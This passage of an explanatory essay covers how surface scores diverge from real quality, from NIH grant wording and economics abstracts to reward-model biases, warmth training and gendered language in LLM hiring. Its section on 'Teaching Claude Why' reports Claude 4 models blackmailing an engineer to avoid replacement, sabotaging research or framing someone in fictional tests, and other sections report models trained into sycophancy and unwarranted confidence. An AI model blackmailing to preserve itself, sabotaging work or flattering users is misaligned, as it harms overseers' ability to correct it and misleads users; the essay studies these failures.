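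Trial registrations provide a little more evidence. Xie and colleagues found 45 trials that named a population in their entry criteria in January 2025 and belonged to grants whose summaries later dropped the name. By September 2026, seven of these trials (16%) had also dropped it from their criteria, compared with 5 of 105 (5%) for grants with unchanged summaries. Practice may have changed in some cases, though chance could explain the difference. New trials that named the population were about equally common in the two groups, at 6.4% and 6.2% of cases.

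On this evidence, the summaries changed much more than the trials did. But trials are hard to change once they are recruiting, and 20 months is a short time in medical research, so any larger change would appear in what scientists propose next.

NIH's published spending figure for the category fell from $2.61 billion in 2024 to $1.94 billion in 2025. In the awards that Xie and colleagues analysed, which cover most of that money, projects that lost the category after losing the name accounted for about a fifth of the net fall. Changes in wording therefore explain some of the drop but not all of it, and the published totals alone don't show how much was a cut in research.

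### Economics papers that nobody screened

Economics working papers are a useful comparison because federal officials had no control over their wording and most had no federal funding. If economists still avoided the flagged words, they were probably reacting to political pressure rather than a request for edits.

Rohner, Vanden Eynde and Widmer (2026), in *Science under Threat?*, collected 28,081 papers released between January 2020 and June 2026. They compared American universities that get an above-median share of their research funding from the federal government with those that get less. They used a language model to check whether each flagged word in an abstract concerned gender, race or the environment, since economists also write about "equity" in companies and "bias" in statistics.

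After the list became public in early 2025, the share of papers that used a flagged word in one of these senses fell by 2.7 percentage points at the more dependent universities, relative to the others. The change is large because only about 11% of all papers used a flagged word this way. Excluding papers that acknowledged federal funding gave a similar result. When the researchers classified each author by their own university instead of the team's, the fall was 1.2 points and not statistically significant. A plain count of abstracts with any flagged word showed no fall, because technical uses of the words masked the decline.

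Rohner and colleagues then asked whether the papers had changed their subject or only their vocabulary. They divided the decline according to each paper's main research question:

| Type of paper | Fall in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Main question about gender, race or the environment | 1.5 |
| Main question about something else | 1.2 |
| Total | 2.7 |

About half the decline therefore came from papers whose research question was about the flagged topics. Neither that part of the decline nor the rest is statistically significant on its own, and the data cannot show that one is larger than the other.

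This is weaker evidence than it appears to be that economists abandoned the topics, because a paper enters the first row only if its abstract contains a flagged word. A paper on the pay of women and men drops out of the row if its abstract avoids every listed term, even though its author is still studying the topic. Rohner and colleagues acknowledge this, so they also had the model classify each abstract by topic without using the list.

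For the environment, use of the flagged words fell by 1.0 point, but the share of papers on the topic stayed about the same. Economists at the more dependent universities seem to have kept writing about the environment but avoided the listed terms, although the estimates are imprecise. The terms were easy to avoid because, before 2025, only a quarter of papers on the environment used a flagged word in its environmental sense.

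Gender and race are harder to write about without the listed words, which appeared in 85% of papers on those topics. Use of the flagged words fell by 1.8 points, and the fall was 1.7 points when the researchers also counted papers on these topics that did not use them. If economists had only switched to synonyms, the second figure should have been much closer to zero. This suggests that they wrote somewhat less about these topics, but chance could explain either fall.

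An earlier episode suggests that writers change both their wording and what they study. In 2003, members of Congress challenged NIH grants for research on sexual behaviour, but NIH did not cancel any of them. Xie and colleagues cite a later survey of the scientists involved, in which about half said they had removed "red flag" words from later titles and abstracts, and 17% said they had dropped studies.

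### Telling changed words from changed substance

A count of listed words cannot separate the two alone, however carefully somebody compiled the list. Researchers need at least two other measurements. One is a judgement of what the text is about, made without the list. The other is a record that the text does not produce, such as who enrolled in a trial or whom a company hired. Different combinations suggest different explanations:

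| Listed words | Topic, judged without the list | Outside record | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall | Unchanged | Unchanged | Writers used synonyms |
| Fall | Fades | Unchanged | Writers described the same work differently |
| Fall | Fades | Changes too | The work changed |
| Rise | Grows | Unchanged | Writers talked more and did the same |

The environmental papers resemble the case in the first row, except that Rohner and colleagues had no outside record. Many of the edited NIH projects may belong in the second row, and the companies that Baker and colleagues criticise belong in the last.

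Researchers should follow the same projects or companies over time where they can. A comparison in one year might show that a category and the outside records disagree, but not whether they always did. Xie and colleagues could link the loss of the category to the edits because they had both versions of each summary. NIH's public record includes neither the earlier text nor the date of the change, so an organisation that wants others to be able to check its figures should keep both.

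An audit also has to include items whose label did not change. For example, a category might shrink from 1,000 projects to 800, with no new ones. Auditors check 50 of the 200 that left and find that 30 are doing the same work as before, which suggests about 120 in all. They then check 50 of the 800 that stayed and find that five have stopped the work, which suggests about 80. That leaves an estimated 840 projects doing the work (720 that stayed and 120 that left), a fall of about 160, compared with 200 for the category. If the auditors had checked only the projects that left, they would have estimated a fall of 80.

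The outside record must date from after the edit. Enrolment figures from 2023 can show that a name was informative then, but not what the project did in 2026. It also helps if the record is hard to change. Rewriting a sentence about recruitment takes a minute, while enrolling different patients takes months and leaves evidence in several places.

Finally, the record should not come from the decision that the score is supposed to inform. In December 2025 NIH introduced a program that checks applications for at least 235 terms. According to a lawsuit cited by Xie and colleagues, who had not seen the underlying data, the program's makers chose the terms from words that were frequent in the grants NIH had terminated that year. If this account is right, the program would agree well with those terminations whether or not they were sound.

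## What happens when a language model is trained against a surface score?

Companies cut listed words from their reports because someone decided the count mattered. A language model can learn to improve its score in training without any such decision, and over many rounds a small gap between the score and the quality it is named after can become large. For example, some detoxified models got worse at writing about minorities. Researchers have since learned more about when such side effects appear, and a team at Anthropic has found a kind of training that improved behaviour well beyond the test it targeted.

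### A bias score that fell while the pattern stayed

An early example comes from word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words. In 2016 Bolukbasi and colleagues proposed a score for their gender bias. Subtracting the numbers for "she" from the numbers for "he" gives a direction, and a word's bias is how far it points along that direction:

$$\text{bias}(w)=\vec{w}\cdot(\vec{he}-\vec{she})$$

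They then removed this component from every word that is not gendered by definition, so "mother" kept its gender but "nurse" scored zero. Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, accepted that the method removed the gender direction perfectly but argued that it mostly hid the bias.

In an invented example, each word has only two numbers. The first gives the word's position along the gender direction, and the second stands for everything else about how people use the word.

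| Word | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse | (−0.6, 0.8) | (0, 0.8) |
| Receptionist | (−0.5, 0.6) | (0, 0.6) |
| Captain | (0.5, −0.6) | (0, −0.6) |

All three words now have a bias score of zero, but "nurse" is still close to "receptionist" and far from "captain". A program that learned to treat "nurse" as a woman's job could still treat "receptionist" the same way.

Gonen and Goldberg found this pattern in real embeddings. They took the 1,000 words that had been most biased and used an algorithm to sort them into two groups from the debiased numbers alone. The groups matched the original gender of 92.5% of the words, compared with 99.9% before debiasing. A newer method, which concentrates gender in one number that users can drop, did little better, at 85.6%. They also trained a classifier on 1,000 words to predict the original gender of 4,000 others. It was right 88.9% of the time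 for the older method and 96.5% for the newer one, compared with 50% for random guessing.

They mainly worried that a program for screening CVs could learn to favour men from such indirect clues. They did not test one, and a program does not always use the information available to it. But the result shows that a bias score of zero did not mean there was no bias.

Later researchers moved from word embeddings to whole language models and found that reducing one bias can increase another. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (Chand, Baca and Ferrara, 2025) tested four methods, including two versions of the 2016 subtraction, on ten models. It measured how often a model gave a higher probability to a stereotyped sentence than to one that contradicted the stereotype. For example, "My neighbor is Hispanic" was followed by a sentence saying either that the neighbour speaks no English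 or that the neighbour went to college and teaches. Targeting one kind of bias sometimes reduced it, but frequently made another kind worse or made the model less coherent. The test has only 78 items on religion, so small changes in the religion score mean little.

In *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026) trained three models on questions about gender and then tested them on nine attributes. One question describes two preschool teachers, a man and a woman, and asks which is good at the job. Some versions of the story contain the answer, and in the others the right reply is "not answerable". Accuracy improved for most attributes overall. But when the story gave no answer, accuracy on questions about physical appearance fell significantly in all three models, and it also fell for sexual orientation and disability.

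An average score can hide an increase in guessing. If accuracy rises from 60% to 80% on questions that have an answer and falls from 80% to 70% on those that don't, the average rises from 70% to 75%, even though the model guesses about people more often. Lower accuracy does not prove that the guesses follow stereotypes, since a wrong answer can name either person. Paraschou and colleagues cite Bai and colleagues, who found that models trained to give unbiased answers still made biased associations when tested indirectly.

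### How reward models come to favour surface features

Developers rarely train current models against a word count. They more often use a reward model, which learns from people's choices. This makes it seem closer to a measure of real quality, but it can also learn shortcuts.

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested for five such features: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. They used counterfactual pairs, two versions of an answer that differ mainly in one feature. A language model rewrote an answer to add the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it, so that both versions were the model's rewrites. One pair has a plain sentence about how exercise helps to maintain healthy blood pressure and a version that refers to "hemodynamic homeostasis". For each feature, people judged 100 pairs, with three judgements per pair.

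The researchers then calculated two numbers. Skew is the share of pairs in which the reward model scored the version with the added feature higher. Miscalibration is the share of pairs in which the reward model disagreed with the majority of people. The two can differ widely. If people choose the jargon in 50 of 100 pairs and the reward model chooses it in the other 50, both have a skew of 50%, but miscalibration is 100%.

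Across four reward models, average miscalibration was 39.4%. For jargon and vagueness it was above 50%, meaning the models matched people's choices less often than chance would. The models chose the version with a list 89.5% of the time, but people liked lists too, so miscalibration there was only about 15%. Chatbots that researchers use as judges, including GPT-4o, chose the flattering version in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs, compared with about half for people.

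Part of the cause may be small imbalances in the training data. In a sample of 2,500 pairs, when only one answer used a list, annotators had chosen it 65.5% of the time, compared with 54.4% for jargon. A reward model trained on many such pairs can turn a slight preference into a much more consistent one. In the counterfactual pairs, the five features slightly put people off (an average correlation of −0.12 with their choices) but raised the reward (+0.36 with the reward models' choices).

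Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to correct this by adding training pairs in which the answer with the unwanted feature is labelled as worse. Average miscalibration fell to 32.5%, with drops of 22.8 points for vagueness and 17.1 points for jargon. But it rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. The reward models had already chosen flattery less often than people did, and the extra training made them choose it even less often.

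Some newer reward models have similarly overcorrected for length. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models on school mathematics, where a correct answer can be padded without becoming wrong. The oldest model favoured padded answers. Several newer ones, whose developers had chosen training data to remove that preference, penalised padding so much that they sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one.

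All five reward models also penalised expressions of doubt. When a correct answer began with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think", their accuracy at choosing it over a wrong one fell by an average of 22.6%. They also scored blunt wrong answers above hedged ones. Training on such a reward encourages a language model to sound certain whether or not it is right.

Fein and colleagues then removed the unwanted directions from the reward models' internal numbers, much as Bolukbasi and colleagues had done with words. This worked fairly well for length, hedging and the order of answers, but not for flattery or a preference for particular language models' styles. The last two seem to be spread across many directions.

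### Subtracting one feature from the reward

Suppose that developers do manage to remove one bias from a reward. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, asked what happens when they train a language model with the corrected version. The usual training objective is

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\big[\tilde R(x,y)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $\tilde R(x,y)$ is the imperfect reward for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, $\pi$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before training. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far training has moved the model from its starting point, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving. In the ideal solution, the model gives each answer a probability proportional to

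$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\tilde R(x,y)/\beta}$$

The result of training therefore depends on both the reward and the starting model. An answer that the starting model never gives will not appear, however high its reward.

A common correction estimates how much the reward depends on one feature and subtracts that amount:

$$\tilde R'(x,y)=\tilde R(x,y)-g_i\,\phi_i(x,y)$$

In this formula, $\phi_i$ is the amount of the feature, such as length, and $g_i$ is how much the reward rises as that amount increases and the other measured features stay the same. Researchers estimate $g_i$ on a fixed collection of texts, called the audit set.

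Suppose a hypothetical reward starts at 1, adds 2 for a long answer and adds 1 for a confident one. Correcting for length removes the 2 points added for a long answer.

| Answer | Real worth | Original reward | Corrected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long, padded and correct | 0.5 | 3 | 1 |
| Short, plain and correct | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Short, confident and wrong | 0 | 2 | 2 |

We now train two models with each reward, setting $\beta$ to 1. Before training, both give the long answer 60% of the time. The careful model gives the plain answer the other 40% of the time. The bluffing model gives the plain answer 10% of the time and the wrong answer 30% of the time.

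| Starting model | Reward | Long answers | Confident wrong answers | Average worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Original | 92% | 0% | 0.54 |
| Careful | Corrected | 60% | 0% | 0.70 |
| Bluffing | Original | 83% | 15% | 0.43 |
| Bluffing | Corrected | 40% | 54% | 0.26 |

The correction shortens both models' answers, as intended. It improves the careful model but makes the bluffing one much worse, because without the bonus for length, sounding confident is the easiest way to get a high reward.

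Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. They classify corrections by what happens to real quality and whether other unwanted features shift:

| Real quality | Other unwanted features stay the same | Another unwanted feature shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Success with a side effect |
| Stays the same | No useful effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

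No test on the audit set can distinguish all these outcomes. In the example, the audit set contains the same three answers whichever model the developers plan to train, so every score calculated from it is the same. An auditor who knew the real worth of each answer could see that the reward for bluffing is too high, but not whether the trained model would bluff. Lamparth and colleagues prove the general result by constructing four starting models with the same audit set, reward and correction. After training, one ends in success, one in success with a side effect, one in substitution and one in overcorrection.

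They also prove that testing the trained models' answers is enough to identify the outcome, if the testers can measure real quality and have a full list of the unwanted features. Both conditions are hard to meet. Developers use a reward model because they can't measure real quality directly, and nobody can list every feature that might shift. In practice, a test can only rule out substitution among the features it measures.

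### Shorter answers, more confidence and less accuracy

Lamparth and colleagues also produced the effect in a real model. They trained Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta, with a good public reward model and subtracted a penalty from the reward for each token (a word or part of a word). The strongest penalty was eight points per 100 tokens. They ran each setting four times.

| Measure | Without penalty | With strongest penalty |
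|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Confidence the model expressed | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on open trivia questions | 56% | 41% |
| Chance of more confidence in a right answer than in a wrong one | 72% | 65% |

Accuracy on a multiple-choice test did not change, so a developer who checked only length and that test would have called the penalty a success. Training without the penalty did not change confidence or trivia accuracy, so the penalty probably caused the changes in both.

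It is less clear from the experiment how the penalty lowered accuracy. Confidence rose by only four points, while accuracy fell by 15. Shorter answers may have reduced accuracy directly, for instance by leaving less room to recall related facts, and the extra confidence may have been a separate effect. Lamparth and colleagues class the result as harmful substitution, because confidence shifted while accuracy fell.

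A length penalty might also have increased flattery. In 14,375 replies from eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, replies that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than those that did not. However, flattery did not change significantly in the training experiment. A correlation between two features can suggest what a penalty might change, but training is needed to find out whether it does.

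The researchers then surveyed 30 published papers on correcting such biases. Five showed real quality falling in at least one setting, two of them only when Lamparth and colleagues retested the methods. Another 12 reported that the trained model had improved but did not track the other features needed to rule out a side effect. The remaining 13 did not measure the trained model's real quality. None of the 30 measured confidence in the trained model's answers. The papers therefore lack the evidence to show that their corrections removed a bias rather than moved it. The corrections did not necessarily fail, and many may have done more good than harm.

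One of the repeated tests shows that a correction can pass an audit and still fail. When the researchers pooled answers to many prompts from a standard set of instructions, a published method for removing length bias cut the average correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But among answers to the same prompt in that set, all four of the newer reward models tended to score shorter answers higher after the correction, and for three of them the link with length was stronger than before. On mathematics questions, the same four tended to score longer answers higher. Training rewards a model according to how possible answers to the same prompt compare, so the pooled correlation measured the wrong comparison.

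### Training a model to sound warm

Training on examples can also change the surface of a model's writing, without a reward. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) took 1,617 conversations between people and ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite the 3,667 replies in a warmer tone, instructing it to keep every fact. They then trained five models, from Llama 8B to GPT-4o, to imitate the rewritten replies.

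The instructions appear in an earlier version, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025). They specify the voice of the user's "closest and most supportive friend", with reassurance and validation of the user's feelings. Validating feelings should not require agreeing with false beliefs, but when asked whether shop-bought vegetarian food commonly contains hidden meat, a warm Llama 70B said how glad it was that the user had asked, then said that many such products can contain it.

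Warmth training raised the chance of a wrong answer by an average of 7.4 percentage points across four tests of factual, medical and conspiracy-related questions. The increase was 11 points when the user stated a false belief and 11.9 when the user expressed sadness. Most of the models did about as well as before on standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics, so a developer who relied on those tests would have missed the change.

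To check whether any training on these conversations would have the same effect, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on replies rewritten in a cold, direct style. The change in errors ranged from a rise of three points to a fall of 13. This is good evidence that tone matters, but a direct style may itself encourage a model to contradict people, and the comparison has no group trained on the original replies.

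Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) added that group in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*. They trained three small models on 15,870 conversations from the same source, once with the original replies and once with warm ones. The table shows the average fall in accuracy across the three models, calculated from their published results.

| Test | Original replies | Warm replies |
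|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 7.0 points | 6.7 points |
| Common misconceptions | 7.0 points | 5.7 points |
| Medical exam questions | 5.0 points | 5.3 points |

In this set-up, warmth added almost nothing to the damage from training. Shi and colleagues attribute the damage to the mismatch between long chat conversations and short factual questions. That is a reasonable explanation for their own results but a less convincing one for the earlier study, where cold training on the same conversations did little harm. Shi and colleagues used almost ten times as many conversations, and their models were much smaller than most of those in the earlier study, so training of any kind may have done more damage and hidden an effect of tone. The comparison also left out sad users who stated false beliefs, with whom warm models had done especially badly.

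In another experiment, they built a smaller set of training examples that resembled the tests and wrote two sets of replies. One was warm throughout. The other was direct for mathematics, firm when the user was wrong, professional for medicine and warm for emotional support. The honesty test checks whether a model under pressure contradicts what it otherwise states as its belief. Training on the uniformly warm replies lowered all three models' scores, by 23, 9 and 13 points. With the varied replies, two models' scores fell by 8 and 6 points and the third's rose by 20. Applying warmth everywhere did seem to make models less honest, though warmth does not seem to explain the general loss of accuracy in the first experiment.

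The score may also be a poor match for human judgement. Ibrahim and colleagues measured warmth by using GPT-2 to estimate whether a text was more likely to follow words such as "My friend said" or "The stranger said". When Shi and colleagues compared this score with people's judgements of which of two answers was more empathetic, it agreed with them on only 31% of pairs, while GPT-4o agreed on 78%. Empathy is not quite the same as warmth, and Ibrahim and colleagues had separately confirmed that people found their trained models warmer. A developer who trained a model to maximise the GPT-2 score would have less reason to expect people to find it warmer.

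Shi and colleagues trained one model against an empathy score of their own. Its empathy rose, but its factual recall and honesty fell. Training against a score is closer to strict optimisation than imitating warm examples is, but this was a single run with one small model.

Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, report that warmth training also makes models easier to trick into producing harmful text. Ibrahim and colleagues had found no such change on their test. Cheung and Yang suspect that the choice of examples could be responsible, and built a training set in which disagreeable users get warm but calming replies.

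Pushing a model away from warmth can also cause problems. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight current models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, in 390 situations that invited flattery and 110 in which the user deserved validation. Without any training, adding a single instruction to put accuracy first reduced flattery in every model. It also made the models fail more often when validation was the right response, and 51% of those new failures were severe.

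### Training on advice and reasons

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) found an important exception to the apparent pattern that any narrow training target causes trouble somewhere else. Anthropic's Claude 4 models had sometimes behaved badly when working on their own in fictional tests. In one test, a model that learned it was about to be replaced might blackmail an engineer. Other tests gave it a chance to sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did something of this kind in 22% of cases.

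The team first trained the model on about 10,000 similar situations in which the assistant behaved well, but this reduced the rate only to 15%. They then generated the replies with extra instructions that encouraged the assistant to consider its values, and deleted those instructions before training. These replies more often explained why the bad action would be wrong, and the rate fell to about 3%. With nearly three times as much data, it fell to about 1%.

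Their other approach trained Claude on conversations in which the user, rather than Claude, faced the dilemma. The user asked for advice about a situation in which they could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a rule or avoiding oversight, and Claude gave a thoughtful answer. Claude had no tools in these conversations and faced no threat. This training also reduced the rate to about 1%, using 3 million tokens of text instead of 85 million.

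| Training examples | Similar to the test? | Bad behaviour on the test |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Good behaviour | Yes | 15% |
| Good behaviour with more ethical reasoning | Yes | 3%, or 1% with more data |
| Advice, without a final rewrite | No | 19% |
| Advice, rewritten to fit Claude's constitution | No | 1% |

Claude's constitution is Anthropic's written account of how Claude should behave and why. In the final rewrite, Claude read the relevant part and revised each answer to match it.

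The best versions of the two approaches did equally well on the test. In a separate automated audit for many kinds of misbehaviour, training on test-like situations did not reduce misbehaviour, while the model trained on advice did best overall. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model whose training included the test-like situations, shows the same weakness. It almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

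Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about well-behaved AIs. A large set of these documents and stories reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though the stories were not about blackmail. In separate runs, the benefit of training on documents about the constitution lasted through later reinforcement learning.

### Why some training carries over

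The training material seems to matter more than the method, since the choice between rewards and examples cannot by itself explain the difference. Warmth training used examples and did harm, while Kutasov and colleagues report similar effects when they used their test-like situations in reinforcement learning.

The clearest difference is how much of the answer the target covers. A length penalty targets only length and leaves the rest of the answer to an imperfect reward. Warm rewriting changed the tone of replies without teaching the model what to do when a friendly answer and a true one conflict. The advice examples contained many conflicts between what a user wanted and what would be right, and the rewrite applied a written standard to the whole answer. The varied tone used by Shi and colleagues was partly similar, since it included firm replies to users who were wrong, and it protected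 honesty better than uniform warmth did.

A model trained on examples that resemble the test can score well by learning to recognise the test, so developers can infer little from its score about how it behaves in other situations. The same score after training on ordinary advice is much better evidence, because a narrow trick for spotting a blackmail test would be hard to learn from a conversation about a copyright dispute. Using examples unlike the test may also make the training itself more effective.

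It is still a conjecture that reasons made the training carry over. Adding reasons to test-like examples greatly improved the test score, but apparently not the audit result. Advice examples without the final rewrite were just as unlike the test as those with it, yet they barely helped. Good results on both the test and the audit came only when the examples were unlike the test and the answers were carefully written, and the rewrite may have improved those answers in ways unrelated to reasons. Kutasov and colleagues say they lack a full explanation for several of their findings.

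An experiment could separate these causes by training the same model separately on four sets of examples, which would differ in whether they resemble the test and whether they include reasons. The sets would need to match in length and writing quality, and each trained model would get the same audit. Other laboratories would also need to repeat the experiment, since all the evidence comes from Anthropic's own models and training system.

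No one has shown that reasons would remain a reliable measure once a model is trained against them. If developers rewarded a model for text that sounds ethically thoughtful, it might learn the phrases of moral reasoning as easily as other models learned to sound confident or use jargon. The audit would have to catch this, but the audit is also a score. In its work on automated alignment research, Anthropic has cautioned that such audits are "only proxies for real-world misalignment".

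## Do language models that read text respond to the listed words?

Job boards use language models to suggest vacancies to job seekers, and employers use them to screen applications, so a model may read an advert before a person does. If the model responds to "competitive" or "supportive", a word that hardly affects people could still affect who sees the advert or who gets an interview. Automated screening is also being challenged in court. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) reports that a federal judge in California ruled in June 2026 that Workday, which makes screening software, must face claims that its algorithms discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers.

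### Forty adverts written from the 2011 lists

Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, changed the job advert, whereas most audits of hiring models change the candidate and keep the advert the same. With help from Google's Gemini, they wrote 20 adverts full of masculine words from the 2011 lists and 20 full of feminine ones. They gave these to six small models that anyone can download, with 3 to 8 billion parameters each. They asked each model to act as a recruitment agent and rate, from 1 to 10, how strongly it would recommend the job to a candidate. The prompt gave almost no information about the candidate except their sex.

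| Candidate | Masculine advert | Feminine advert | Difference | Rank-biserial correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | 6.72 | 7.53 | 0.82 | 0.309 |
| Man | 6.85 | 7.11 | 0.26 | 0.118 (not significant) |

The rank-biserial correlation compares scores in pairs. Women received 120 scores for each type of advert, which makes 14,400 possible pairs of one feminine and one masculine advert. The correlation is the share of pairs in which the feminine advert scored higher, minus the share in which the masculine one did. It would be 1 if the feminine advert always scored higher and 0 if each scored higher equally often. A value of 0.309 means that the feminine advert scored higher in about 65% of pairs, counting each tie as half.

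Women scored 0.42 points above men on the feminine adverts and only 0.13 points below them on the masculine ones, so most of the difference between the sexes came from models recommending feminine-sounding jobs to women. Kitahara and Yamaguchi nevertheless describe the result as a penalty for women under masculine wording. They also report no direct test of whether wording affected women's scores more than men's, and a significant result for one sex and a non-significant result for the other do not establish that it did.

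In the advert for an operations lead, about one word in five matches the masculine list, compared with about one in a hundred in real adverts.

### The words or the job?

The two sets of adverts were also for different jobs. The masculine set included a regional director and a construction project manager, and the feminine set included a receptionist and an early childhood assistant. To find out which part of the advert mattered, the researchers showed the models the titles and the remaining text separately. Without the titles, the difference for women was still 0.69 points (a rank-biserial correlation of 0.272), and the difference for men was 0.28 points and not significant. With only the titles, neither difference was significant.

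This does not isolate the effect of the wording. The researchers removed the job titles instead of giving both versions the same one, and the descriptions still reveal the job. One masculine description involves supervising a plant floor, and one feminine description involves looking after young children. A model that associates women with childcare could produce the same result without responding to "gentle" or "affectionate". But titles like "Early Childhood Assistant" also identify the job, and they made no difference on their own. The wording probably has some effect, but measuring it would require describing the same job in both styles, as in the 2011 experiments with students.

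When the same models played job seekers, the effect on women disappeared. Female personas rated their interest at 8.35 for masculine adverts and 8.47 for feminine ones. A model's response to the same words can therefore depend on the role the prompt gives it. The result is not evidence against the 2011 finding that women liked masculine adverts less, because a model playing a woman faces none of the financial or social consequences of taking a job.

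### Cultural fit and the race label

For race, Kitahara and Yamaguchi wrote 20 pairs of adverts with the same title in each pair. One version described equal-opportunity policies and often welcomed applicants from under-represented groups. The other used "coded exclusion", their term for phrases about polish, tradition and fitting in with the existing culture. They adapted these phrases from a sociologist's study of interviews at elite firms, not from a word list.

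| Candidate | Inclusive advert | Coded exclusion | Fall | Rank-biserial correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 7.16 | 6.16 | 1.00 | 0.324 |
| Asian American | 8.26 | 6.69 | 1.57 | 0.646 |
| Hispanic American | 8.38 | 6.41 | 1.97 | 0.758 |
| Black | 8.45 | 6.25 | 2.20 | 0.742 |

These effects are much larger than those for gender, but the three minority groups still scored slightly higher than White candidates under coded exclusion. Their scores fell further because they had started higher. An advert that explicitly welcomes minority applicants is arguably better to recommend to them, so part of the fall may come from losing the welcome rather than from words like "polished". A neutral version of the advert would have separated the two effects. One model, Mistral, was an exception to the average and rated non-White candidates 1.27 points below White ones under coded exclusion.

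The researchers removed the demographic label in only one experiment, in which the models played job seekers of different races. With race "not specified", interest was 0.73 points lower for the coded adverts than for the inclusive ones. With a label, the drop was 0.68 points for White personas, 1.08 for Asian American, 1.25 for Hispanic American and 1.60 for Black personas. Kitahara and Yamaguchi conclude that the label is the main cause of the differences between groups, but this is true almost by definition, since there are no groups to compare without labels. The drop without a label is more informative, because it was nearly half the drop for Black personas. Nobody ran the same check for gender or for the recruiter's role.

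### Real adverts and a forced choice

*Who Gets the Callback?* used 332,044 real job adverts from an Indian government portal. For each advert, the researchers asked six models, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, whether to interview "Mr. X" or an equally qualified "Ms. X", then asked again with the candidates in the opposite order.

| Model | Women chosen | Women chosen, order reversed |
|---|---|---|
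| Ministral | 1.4% | 99.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 17.3% | 19.6% |
| Llama 3.1 | 41.0% | 41.1% |
| Granite 3.1 | 61.3% | 79.6% |
| Llama 3 | 73.2% | 99.5% |
| Gemma 2 | 87.3% | 99.2% |

An auditor would have concluded that Ministral almost never picks women if they had used only the first order, and the opposite if they had used only the second. The researchers did their detailed analysis of language on Llama 3.1, whose overall rate hardly changed between the two orders.

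They scored each advert on the word categories of LIWC. For each standard deviation more of a category, the probability that Llama 3.1 would choose the woman changed by the following amounts:

| Category | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Communication | +1.2 |
| Helping others | +0.7 |
| Power | −0.6 |
| Technology | −1.1 |
| Money | −1.3 |

The directions match the stereotypes behind the 2011 lists. The sizes are roughly two to four times the 0.3% that Castilla and Rho found for human job seekers, although the two studies measured different scores and outcomes. These are correlations across different jobs. Conjunctions such as "and" raised the woman's chances by 1.3 points, and words about money lowered them by the same amount, which suggests that some categories only identify a type of advert.

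Individual words predicted far more, together explaining about half of the variation in the model's choices on adverts held back for testing. But those words included duties and conditions, such as coding, travel and night shifts, as well as "empathy" and "aggression". A word's effect on the model was also only weakly correlated (0.16) with its association with female applicants, among words that appeared in both this study and earlier data from another Indian job site. Editing an advert until Llama 3.1 favoured women would therefore not necessarily make it more attractive to them.

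The models also chose women and men for different jobs. After the researchers adjusted each model to choose women for half of the adverts, five of the six chose them for lower-paid work. The pay gap was about 9% for Granite and Llama 3.1 and 57% for Ministral. Llama 3 chose women for jobs that paid about 16% more. Before this adjustment, Llama 3.1 had a smaller gap, which disappeared when the researchers compared similar jobs in the same occupation and state, so that gap came from the occupations the model chose for women.

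### Changing the words and keeping the name

A cleaner test of wording comes from CVs. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, made four versions of each of 300 CVs. They combined a man's or a woman's name, title and pronouns with either masculine descriptions (such as "decisive" and "technical lead") or feminine ones (such as "empathetic" and "people manager"). The work history stayed the same. Four models then estimated a salary for each version, first as an ordinary recruiter and then as a senior expert. These are the effects for the ordinary recruiter:

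| Model | Man's name | Masculine description | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.4% (not significant) | +1.0% | +0.6% |
| DeepSeek | +1.5% | +1.0% | +2.5% |
| Llama | +1.3% | +2.3% | +3.7% |
| Mistral | +1.2% | +2.5% | +3.7% |

Across both roles, masculine descriptions raised the estimate in all eight cases, by 1.0% to 2.9%, while the name had a significant effect in only four. This is good evidence that models respond to gendered words even when the name stays the same. However, some of the words carry information about the job. A technical lead may well earn more than a people manager, so "decisive" alone might have had a smaller effect.

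Changing the name had no detectable effect on GPT-4o-mini, but changing the description did. The usual audits, which vary only names, could therefore miss a model's response to gendered language.

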